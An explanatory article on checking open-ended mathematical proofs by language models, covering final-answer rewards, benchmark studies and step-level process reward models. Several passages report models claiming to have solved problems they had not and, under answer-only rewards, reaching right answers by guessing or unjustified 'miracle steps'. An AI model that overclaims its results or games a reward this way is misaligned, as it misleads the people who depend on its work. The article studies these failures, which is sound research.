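# Hard-to-Verify Problems and the Checking of Open-Ended Proofs by Language Models

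## What makes a problem hard to verify

A problem is hard to verify when telling a good solution from a bad one takes a lot of work or skill. This matters in artificial intelligence because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to reason largely by training on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could mark. A proof of a previously unproved mathematical statement has no such answer, so a person or a program has to go through the argument, which can be hundreds of pages long, and decide whether it holds.

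### Marking the last line

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI printed a typical competition problem in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of how it trained a model of that name. Positive numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ add up to 17, and $S_n$ is the smallest value that this sum can take:

$$\sum_{k=1}^n \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$$

$S_n$ is a whole number for exactly one $n$, and the task is to find that $n$. A full solution shows that $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$ and then that this is a whole number only when $n = 12$. A marking program can skip this reasoning and just compare the number the model boxed at the end of its response with 12.

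Final-answer checking means accepting a solution because its last line matches a known answer. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this check to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and is updated so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. In RLVR, an automatic check determines the reward. If $o$ is the model's output and $y$ is the reference answer, the reward $R(o, y)$ is 1 when the boxed answer matches $y$ and 0 when it does not, and training raises the average of $R$ over a large set of questions. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 papers, *DeepSeekMath* and *Tulu 3*. It has not changed much since, and *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes comparing a boxed answer with the reference and giving a reward of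 1 or 0.

DeepSeek-AI's procedure shows what the model gets out of so thin a signal. For each question the model wrote 16 separate attempts, and the program marked them all. (A second reward, for keeping to the required layout, can be left aside here.) The training algorithm then compared each attempt with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

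Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", sets how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages outputs like it. If 4 of the 16 attempts end in the right number, each of those 4 gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the other 12 gets about −0.6. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by this method alone, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, producing about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

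The same method works for programming, where a set of test cases serves as the answer key. It does not work for proofs, and DeepSeek-AI left them out of its training data "because it is difficult to determine their correctness." Every attempt to prove a given statement ends with that statement, so a program that compared last lines would give all 16 attempts a 1. In the formula above, no attempt would then differ from the group's mean, and the algorithm would have no basis for reinforcing any of them.

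*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, describes it as a basic limit of final-answer rewards that they can't be applied to theorem proving. It also points out that a model can reach a right answer through bad logic or a lucky error, so even where these rewards can be used, they are an unreliable measure of the reasoning.

### Hard to solve, hard to verify

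How hard a problem is to verify is different from how hard it is to solve, and some very hard problems are easy to check. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares the effort of solving and checking for several tasks. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write.

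Factoring is the standard example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to verify. *Hard to Compute, Simple to Verify* (2022) names it among the problems on which public-key cryptography relies. Most people would have to search for two factors of 8,051, but they could check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. For much longer numbers, the search gets far harder while the multiplication stays quick. The checker doesn't need to trust the solver or know how they found the answer.

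A conjecture, meaning a mathematical statement that people believe but have not proved, can be easy to refute but hard to confirm. Take the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is a prime number for every whole number $n$ from 0 upwards. It holds for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but at $n = 40$ the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false. That refutation is as easy to check as a factorization. Had the claim been true, no list of successful cases, however long, would have proved it. John D. Cook makes a related point in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024): showing that a problem has no solution is typically harder than showing that it has one, because the searcher may not have looked hard enough. A proof avoids this difficulty by covering all the cases with one argument, but a checker then has to verify that argument.

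Cook also describes cases in which a solver can make a solution easier to verify by supplying extra data, called a *certificate*. Establishing that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, for example, but with a certificate anyone can confirm the result quickly.

The difficulty of verification also depends on what the checker already has. Wei observes that a competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, but that somebody had to do the work of writing the key beforehand. This seems to explain RLVR's success in mathematics, where competition problems were easy to verify only because people had already solved them and written down the answers. Nobody has done that work for an unproved conjecture.

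Research proposals are even harder to judge. Two experienced reviewers can agree on every fact in a proposal and still rank it differently, because one cares more about originality and the other about feasibility. Running the study doesn't fully settle the disagreement, since good proposals sometimes fail and poor ones sometimes succeed by luck. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI system on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, and checking is fast, works on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and allows solutions to be ranked. Research proposals lack the first property.

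A problem can therefore be hard to verify for two different reasons. Mathematicians agree to an unusual extent on what makes a proof valid, but checking whether a particular proof meets that standard takes work, and putting in more work helps. People disagree about the standard for judging the proposal, and more work may do little to resolve that.

### Generators, verifiers and their errors

An *open-ended problem* is one whose solution is an argument or other extended work, with no short reference answer to match. An exam question that begins "prove that" is open-ended even if thousands of students have answered it, so an open-ended problem need not be an unsolved one. The *generator* is the model that writes the solution, and the *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether a solution, or one step of it, is correct. One language model can do both jobs at different times. A program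 that only checks whether the boxed answer is 12 is also a verifier, though a very limited one.

Mathematicians normally write *informal proofs*, which use prose and symbols and leave the routine steps for a trained reader to fill in. A *formal proof* is written in a language so exact that a program, such as the proof assistant Lean, can check every inference. Putting a proof into formal language can take the author an enormous amount of extra work. The checking is then mechanical, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means.

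A verifier can reject correct proofs or accept faulty ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Its *true positive rate* is the share of correct proofs (or steps) that it accepts, and its *true negative rate* is the share of faulty ones that it rejects. A verifier that accepts every proof without checking it has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, but if 60 out of 100 proofs are correct, its accuracy is still 60%.

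Even answer-matching programs make mistakes, usually by being too strict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that they have trouble matching equivalent answers in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Rejecting a right answer for its wording lowers the true positive rate. Language models that judge proofs tend to be too lenient. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws, so their true negative rate is low.

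### The argument for step-level verifiers

"The next frontier for LLMs is solving problems that are *hard to verify*," wrote Pandit, Xu and colleagues in *Hard2Verify* (October 2025), which introduces a test of how well models find errors in proofs. Their main example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found "working with Claude", as quoted in Kit Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

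The reasoning behind the claim runs roughly as follows.

1. An open-ended problem has no short answer for a program to match.
2. A proof is only as good as its steps, so checking the proof means checking each step, both for truth and for sufficient justification.
3. Training produces far more attempts than human experts can read.
4. Training on open-ended problems therefore needs automatic verifiers that work at the level of steps.
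5. It is uncertain whether the verifiers that exist are good enough.

There are too few human readers to mark every attempt a model makes in training. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of expert labour to mark 200 model-written solutions, or about two and a half hours each. At that pace, marking the 5.3 million attempts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take about 13 million hours, or more than 6,000 people working full time for a year. This estimate is somewhat high, since the 500 hours included repeated reviews and a training reward can tolerate less careful marking than a benchmark. But even at ten minutes an attempt, marking that one training run would take over 400 people a year.

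The argument supports the need for automatic verifiers better than the need for *step-level* ones. The verifier that Shao and colleagues built lists the problems it finds, then gives the whole proof a single score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. It has to inspect the steps to find problems, but it doesn't score each one. The argument therefore supports the slightly weaker claim that a verifier must inspect the steps, whatever form its judgment takes. Pandit and colleagues also assume that the verifier will be a language model. A proof assistant checks steps automatically too, and far more strictly, but it needs a formal proof.

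Shao and colleagues start from the observation that people can check a proof without a reference solution. A referee reading a new proof has no official version to compare it with, but can still find a gap. This shows that a reference is unnecessary in principle, but it is little evidence that a given model has the referee's skill. Pandit and colleagues investigate whether models do in their experiments.

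How accurate a verifier needs to be depends on how many of the generator's proofs are correct. If 600 of 1,000 proofs are correct, a verifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 80% accepts 540 correct proofs and 80 faulty ones, so about 87% of the proofs it accepts are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 attempts at a much harder problem are correct, the same verifier accepts 9 correct proofs and 198 faulty ones, so an accepted proof has about a 4% chance of being correct. To raise that chance to one half, the verifier would have to reject about 99% of the faulty proofs. It would have to reject an even larger share for a famous conjecture, where nearly every attempt fails.

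## Why a correct conclusion does not show a correct proof

A solution can clearly reach a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning, which is a reason to check its steps. It is less clear how often this happens and whether training on final answers encourages it, and the answers vary a lot from model to model.

### A false proof of a true statement

Take the problem "prove that √12 is irrational", meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Here is an attempt:

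1. Suppose √12 = a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers and the fraction is in lowest terms.
2. Squaring gives a² = 12b², so 12 divides a².
3. Therefore 12 divides a, and a = 12c for some whole number c.
4. Substituting gives 144c² = 12b², or b² = 12c², so 12 divides b² and therefore b.
5. Now 12 divides both a and b, so the fraction was not in lowest terms. This is a contradiction, so √12 is irrational.

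The conclusion is true, but step 3 is wrong because 12 divides 36, which is 6², but doesn't divide 6. Step 4 repeats the error with b. Replacing 12 with 4 throughout, and so 144 with 16, leads by the same argument to the false conclusion that √4, which is 2, is irrational.

Step 3 can be repaired by using 3 instead of 12, because 3 is prime and a prime that divides a² must also divide a. Writing a = 3c gives 9c² = 12b², or 3c² = 4b², so 3 divides b as well, and the contradiction is valid. The repaired and broken proofs end with the same words, and a final-answer check passes both, as it would any other attempt.

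A wrong conclusion is more informative than a correct one because it shows that the proof contains an error. Valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false statement.

When a problem asks for a number, a correct answer is some evidence of a correct argument, because the model could have got the number wrong. The evidence is weaker if the model could easily have reached the number without a correct argument.

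### Right answers with unsound arguments

In early 2025 the leading models did about as well as top human contestants in competitions with numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experienced olympiad competitors marked every solution out of 7. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The models still almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

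Newer models have since surpassed those scores. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts mark newer models on the same six problems, and Grok 4 Heavy reached 76.2% in July 2025. The problems had been public for months by then, and the same model scored only 11.1% on 18 new problems written by olympiad medallists. Greater difficulty probably doesn't explain all of that drop, since Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 69.0% on the old set and 61.1% on the new one. But GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the new problems of the 2026 olympiad soon after the contest, according to results from the evaluation platform MathArena that Enterprise DNA (2026) reported. A jury of three AI models marked that test, so its score isn't fully comparable with the human-marked scores of 2025.

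*Proof or Bluff?* doesn't isolate the gap between correct answers and correct arguments, because USAMO problems are also harder than the ones that models were getting right. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *The Open Proof Corpus* by checking both the answer and the argument on the same problems. It was part of a larger project in which 13 judges marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. For 112 problems with known final answers, they kept only the solutions that ended in the right answer and had the judges mark the reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

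The human marks contain some noise. Two judges marked about a tenth of the corpus independently and agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives $p$ of about 5%. Errors of that size could account for a good part of Gemini's 8%, but not for o3's drop.

A much larger gap appears in IneqMath, a benchmark that Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Its 200 test problems, written by olympiad medallists, ask either for the best possible constant in an inequality or for the correct relation (such as ≥) between two expressions. One language model compares the final answer with the answer key. Four other automatic judges check the working for specific flaws: generalizing from a few examples, skipping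 a necessary justification, rounding where the argument needs exact values, and miscalculating. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five checks.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and no flaw found | Share of right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
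| Average of all 29 models | 43.0% | 5.0% | 12% |

Grok 3 mini has the most right answers in the table and the fewest sound solutions, and the reverse is true of o3. Guessing explains some of this, because always picking the most common relation would answer 26% of the relation problems correctly.

These figures probably overstate the problem, though. The judge for skipped justifications failed 85% of solutions on average, far more than any other judge, and whether a skipped step counts as a gap depends on the grading standard. The human judges of the Open Proof Corpus had guidelines on which omissions to tolerate. IneqMath's four flaw judges are also imperfect (the weakest agreed with human labels 71% of the time on a development set), and a single objection is enough to fail a solution. The models also had a default limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per response, and o3's overall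 score rose to about 31% with a higher limit.

The gap between correct answers and correct reasoning seems to be smaller in more recent models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found answers correct about 16 percentage points more often than the reasoning behind them, and reports that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. The newest figures come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes how MathArena replaced its competition problems with questions from recent research papers. One of its tests, BrokenArXiv, asks a model to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to determine whether the model claimed to have one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed a proof on the August 2026 questions, and on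 a companion set of final-answer questions it labelled every wrong answer as a guess. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on the platform, still sometimes claimed incorrect proofs.

This is a big change from 2025, when only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect model solutions in the Open Proof Corpus included an admission of failure. But BrokenArXiv measures something slightly different from the earlier studies. It would not penalize a model for the bad proof that √12 is irrational, because that statement is true.

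### What answer-only rewards reinforce

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, sums up verifiable rewards as "check the destination, skip the path." Suppose that 4 of DeepSeek-R1's 16 attempts at a question end in the right number, but only one derived it and the other three guessed it from a pattern in small cases. Training reinforces all four equally, so three quarters of the reinforcement goes to guessing. Another attempt, with a sound argument but an arithmetic slip in the last line, gets the same negative advantage as nonsense.

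RLVR doesn't always make reasoning worse, because it strengthens whichever approach reaches right answers more often. Suppose guessing succeeds 30% of the time on some problem. Training favours careful derivation if it succeeds 95% of the time, but favours guessing if the problem is so hard for the model that derivation succeeds only 5% of the time. The harm should therefore be greatest on problems near or beyond the model's limits, and should lessen as models improve.

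A model is especially likely to be rewarded for guessing on multiple-choice questions, since a random choice among four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model trained on such questions, acknowledges that the model could learn to answer correctly without mastering the clinical logic.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on final answers alone and sorted its unsound solutions that had correct answers into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two 6s. Another is the "miracle step", where a confused derivation jumps to the right expression without justification.

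To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other types of flaw. So the model often had access to the answer before it reasoned. It had probably memorized some answers from its earlier training data, though the researchers call the link only a correlation.

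They then trained another copy of the model with a different reward. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme, and a separate scoring model used it to rate the whole solution from 0 to 10. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. With 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the answer-trained model produced at least one sound solution with the right answer for 26.7% of the problems, and the model trained with marking schemes did so for 62.6%. Minor errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the longer solutions spelled out more steps.

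The experiment shows that rewarding reasoning produces sounder solutions than rewarding answers. It doesn't show that answer-only training made the model's reasoning worse, which would require a comparison with the model before training. Gemini both wrote the marking schemes and judged the final results, although checks against human marks found no preference for the new method.

Training verifiers has given more direct evidence that rewarding correct answers can reinforce bad reasoning. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reaching the right verdict on a proof, whatever reasoning they wrote. Sometimes a model repeated phrases or jumped to a verdict, happened to be right, and received the reward. Such behaviour then became more frequent, and in the runs that collapsed, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 training steps of the first visible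 signs. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model withhold the reward when the reasoning was visibly broken. Because a random choice between two verdicts is right half the time, luck played a larger part here than it would in a problem with a three-digit answer.

Answer-only training can also leave models with more mundane habits that hurt their proofs. On a USAMO problem that asked for all values of $k$ with a certain property, Petrov and colleagues saw the model QwQ correctly deduce that every even number works. It then reasoned that it should give a single whole number, and gave 2 as its boxed final answer.

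### Problems with a checkable witness

An obvious objection is that some famous open problems never needed anyone to judge a proof. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this in 1966 with four:

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which a program can confirm immediately. The numbers are a *finite witness*, data that lets a program confirm a claim without an answer key. If enough open problems had such witnesses, RLVR could extend far into research mathematics without a verifier that reads arguments.

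A program can check many mathematical results. For example, the kissing number in 12 dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Given exact coordinates for 840 such spheres, a program can check all 352,380 pairs for overlap and so prove that the kissing number is at least 840. Program-checked rewards work very well for searches for better constructions or numerical bounds of this kind.

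But the witness establishes only a lower bound. An upper bound is a claim about every possible arrangement, and no list of coordinates can establish it. A small change to the question can also mean that no single witness would settle it. One of the MathArena problems that Dekoninck and colleagues describe is to prove that there are infinitely many different arrangements of 840 spheres in 12 dimensions. A program can check any one of these arrangements, but it cannot check infinitely many.

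What matters is the logical form of the statement. "There is an $x$ with property $P$" has a finite witness if a program can check $P$ for a given $x$. "Every $x$ has property $P$" has one only for its refutation. The Riemann hypothesis is of the second kind. Its usual formulation concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, but Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers, namely that for every $n \geq 1$,

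$$\sigma(n) \leq H_n + e^{H_n} \ln(H_n)$$

Here $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the numbers that divide $n$, and $H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n}$. For $n = 12$ the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32, so the inequality holds narrowly. As with the claim about $n^2 + n + 41$, a single failing value of $n$ would disprove the inequality, but it can't be proved by checking individual values, however many of them hold.

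IneqMath recasts inequalities to be proved as questions with short answers. "Prove that $a + b \geq 2\sqrt{ab}$ for all positive $a$ and $b$" becomes "find the largest $C$ such that $a + b \geq C\sqrt{ab}$ always holds", with the answer 2. Setting $a = b = 1$ is enough to show that $C$ can't be larger than 2. Showing that $C = 2$ always works still requires a proof of the original inequality, for instance from the fact that $(\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b})^2$ is never negative. A model can try a few values, guess 2 and get full marks for the answer without writing a proof.

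The recast question also needs an answer key, as do MathArena's final-answer questions. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had resolved an open problem, so questions of this kind can cover frontier research. But MathArena could write them only after the papers had supplied the answers. Such questions can therefore test a model, but they don't help decide whether a new proof is correct.

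Some claims about infinitely many cases do reduce to a finite check. To show that $n^3 - n$ is always divisible by 6, it is enough to try $n = 0$ to 5, because the remainder of $n^3 - n$ on division by 6 depends only on the remainder of $n$. A program can do the six calculations, but the argument that these six cases are enough is a small proof, and someone has to check that too. For a harder theorem, the reduction may take most of the effort.

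Every provable claim, including a claim about all cases, has a formal proof as a witness. A proof in ordinary prose still needs a verifier that can follow the argument.

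## What it means to check each step

A step is a part of a proof that draws a conclusion, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. No rule determines where one step ends and the next begins. Pandit and colleagues had the models divide their own solutions into steps, which gave 1,860 steps across 200 solutions, or about nine each. Dividing the same arguments more finely might have given twice as many.

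### True and sufficiently justified

A correct step has to be true, and the proof has to give sufficient grounds for it. A step can meet either requirement without the other. Someone could "prove" that √12 is irrational by asserting it, and that step would be true but unjustified. In the earlier false proof of the same fact, the last step follows from the two before it (if 12 divides both $a$ and $b$, the fraction wasn't in lowest terms), but those two steps are wrong.

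"True" needs some care, because a proof by contradiction starts from a false supposition. No fraction $a/b$ equals √12, so what the proof says about $a$ and $b$ can only be true in the sense that it follows from the supposition. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gives a definition that allows for this. A step with conclusion $a_i$ is valid if

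$$\Gamma_i \cup \Sigma_i \vdash_{\mathcal{T}_i} a_i$$

Here $\Gamma_i$ is what the proof has supposed or established so far, $\Sigma_i$ is any outside result that the step uses, such as a published theorem, and $\mathcal{T}_i$ is routine algebra and logic. The symbol $\vdash$ means "entails". A supposition made for one case is removed from $\Gamma_i$ when that case ends. In the repaired proof about √12, the step "3 divides $a$" starts from $a^2 = 12b^2$, which is in $\Gamma_i$. By $\mathcal{T}_i$, 3 divides $12b^2$ and therefore $a^2$. The step then follows from a fact in $\Sigma_i$, that a prime dividing a square divides the number squared.

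Outside results are a common source of errors, since a real theorem may not apply to the problem. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to confirm that every condition of a cited theorem held, and that the theorem implied what the solution claimed it did. If a solution said that a second case was similar to the first, the annotators had to check that the same argument worked there.

How much justification a step needs depends on the reader. As a rule of thumb, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tells its verifier to report a gap if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader couldn't fill the gap by standard methods. A proof may use the fact about primes without comment, because any trained reader can supply the reason. But no method can fill the gap between "12 divides $a^2$" and "12 divides $a$".

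The rule leaves open what counts as standard. Experts had accepted one proof, but Sun's verifier rejected it for taking for granted that a certain group was linear, meaning roughly that matrices can represent it. Specialists in that field assume this by convention, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The verifier wasn't clearly wrong, since a reader from another field might have raised the same objection.

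### Errors that carry forward

Suppose the first step of a solution is 1 + 1 = 3 and the second is 3 + 5 = 8. The second step is correct on its own, and many school examiners would give credit for it, under a practice called "error carried forward". Pandit and colleagues use this example in their guidelines and mark both steps wrong, because the second depends on the first.

In the false proof about √12, steps 3, 4 and 5 fail under the strict rule. Under the forgiving rule, step 3 fails, and so does step 4, which repeats the mistake with $b$, but step 5 passes.

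The two rules always agree on whether a proof contains an error, because the first wrong step can't have inherited its error from an earlier one. Strict labels are useful for finding which conclusions are safe to use, while forgiving labels give a better estimate of how many repairs the proof needs. Pandit and colleagues' annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, but these are not 780 separate mistakes.

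Some researchers avoid the choice. *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests how well models find errors in solutions, requires them to find only the earliest error, on the grounds that it is debatable what "correct" means after that. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) avoids the choice only in part. Its experts record the first fatal error, which makes the proof invalid whatever comes later, and list recoverable errors separately. A proof with only recoverable errors isn't fully correct, but its overall argument may still stand.

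### The arithmetic of long proofs

If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a proof of $n$ steps is sound with probability

$$P(\text{sound}) = p^n$$

If each step of a proof is correct with probability $p = 0.99$, independently of the others, a 100-step proof has about a 37% chance of being sound and a 300-step proof has about a 5% chance. A 300-step proof would need $p$ to be about 0.998 to have an even chance.

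The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors in different steps are independent. A model that has misunderstood a definition may make a mistake every time it uses that definition, while a model that has understood the problem may make none. Suppose that half of a model's proofs come from problems where it is always right and half from problems where each step is 98% reliable. The average reliability per step is still 99%, but about 57% of its 100-step proofs are sound. When reliability varies between proofs in this way, the true figure is always higher than the one the formula gives.

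Pandit and colleagues' annotators marked 58% of steps correct. With about nine steps per solution, the formula $p^n$ predicts that fewer than 1% of solutions would be entirely correct, but 42 of 200 (21%) were. Strict marking explains part of the difference, because one early mistake causes a run of later steps to be marked wrong.

A better reading of $p$ is the chance that a step is right *given that every earlier step is right*. The formula then assumes only that this chance stays the same throughout the proof, not that the steps are independent. On that reading, the 21% corresponds to a $p$ of roughly 85%. In practice, the chance varies. Errors in these solutions tended to appear after the first few steps, and in a research proof one lemma (an intermediate result) may be harder than everything else combined. The formula also describes a first draft, and a model that finds a mistake can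 often fix it. Even with these limitations, longer proofs need more reliable steps.

A verifier's errors also compound over a long proof. If it accepts 99% of correct steps and rejects a proof when it rejects any step, it will accept only about 37% of correct 100-step proofs, assuming its errors are independent. A step-level verifier for long proofs therefore needs either an extremely low rate of false alarms or a way to recheck the steps it rejects.

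### From human labels to rollouts

Researchers first built step-level verifiers for problems with final answers. *Process supervision* gives a model feedback on each step, while *outcome supervision* gives it feedback only on the result. An early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), found that the two led to similar final accuracy in school mathematics. The paper points out that bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward good reasoning.

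Process supervision did better on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label 800,000 steps from 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. They used the labels to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each step, in this case with the probability that the step is correct. A solution's score was the product of its step scores, which is the $p^n$ formula with a different $p$ for each step.

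The PRM then picked the best of many solutions to each test problem. Its picks had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for simply taking the most common answer. (All these tests marked only final answers, so they are indirect evidence that the PRM could recognize a correct step.)

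Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. To label a step, a second model, the "completer", finishes the solution from that point eight times, producing eight *rollouts*. The step's "hard" label is 1 if any rollout reaches the known answer and 0 if none does. Its "soft" label is the share of rollouts that reach that answer.

Such a label measures how likely the completer is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. For example, a solution to the problem of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 might say that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 100, when each pair actually adds up to 101. The completer might ignore this step and give the well-known answer, 5,050. If it does so 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds and the false step gets a 1. A correct step can also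 get a 0. If the problem is so hard that the completer solves it from that step only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight rollouts fail. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in rollout labels to this dependence on an imperfect completer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained one PRM on about 860,000 solutions with rollout labels and another on 264,000 samples with human labels, all from the dataset of Lightman and colleagues. On *ProcessBench*, which tests whether a model can find the first error, the human-labelled version scored 56.5 and the rollout version 40.1, despite having over three times as much data. When the PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer, the rollout version did slightly better, with 65.9% against 64.9%. This makes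 sense because rollout labels are based on reaching the correct final answer.

The contrast is greatest for solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On average across four sets of problems, a PRM trained on the original *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, while one trained on human labels located it in 38.2%.

Rollout scores also can't be multiplied together as Lightman and colleagues multiplied theirs. Suppose a ten-step solution is flawless, but the problem is hard enough that the completer has only a 50% chance of reaching the right answer from any point. Each step scores 0.5, so the product is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues got better results by using only the last step's score, which makes the PRM more or less a judge of outcomes again. They also partly fixed the bad labels by keeping a solution for training only if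 the rollouts and a language model acting as judge placed the error at the same step, which discarded about 60% of the data.

These methods don't work for a theorem that has no final answer, because the rollouts have nothing to match. Researchers have since moved towards *generative verifiers*, language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and can therefore, in principle, identify what is wrong with a step.

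### Two errors that a verifier accepted

Pandit and colleagues describe two errors that their annotators caught but a generative verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted. Both errors come from solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

In a solution to problem A6 from 2023, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at one value of the variable, then treated them as equal everywhere. The annotators objected that equality at one value doesn't force the coefficients to match. For example, $x^2$ and $3x - 2$ are equal at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, but at $x = 3$ they are 9 and 7. Two polynomials of degree at most $d$ must agree at $d + 1$ different points to guarantee that they are identical. A verifier that only redoes the calculation will miss this mistake, because the calculation can be correct and the error is in the inference from one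 value to all values.

The other error is an omitted case. Problem A1 from 2024 asks for all real numbers $\alpha$ such that, for every positive whole number $n$, the sum

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \cdots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$. The symbol $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers, and the hard part is excluding everything else. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that every other number is the sum of an odd integer $m$ and a remainder $\beta$ that is at least 2/3 but less than 1. The annotators pointed out that this ignores numbers with $m$ even and $\beta$ between 0 and 1/3.

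The number 0.1 is one of these, with $m = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$. It fails the condition in the problem, because the first nine terms of the sum are 0 and the tenth is 1, and 1 is not a multiple of 10. But the solution gave no reason to exclude it.

The annotators also objected that the solution cited Weyl's equidistribution theorem without stating the estimate it needed or which $n$ to choose. The theorem describes how evenly the fractional parts of certain sequences spread out between 0 and 1. This step is insufficiently justified, but the missing case is a different kind of error because it makes the claim about $m$ and $\beta$ false as written, which trying $\alpha = 0.1$ would have shown.

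### Faults that belong to no single step

A proof can omit a necessary case even if every step in it is correct. For example, it might deal correctly with positive and negative numbers but never mention zero. Each step would pass, but the theorem would remain unproved. This is a serious objection to checking proofs step by step.

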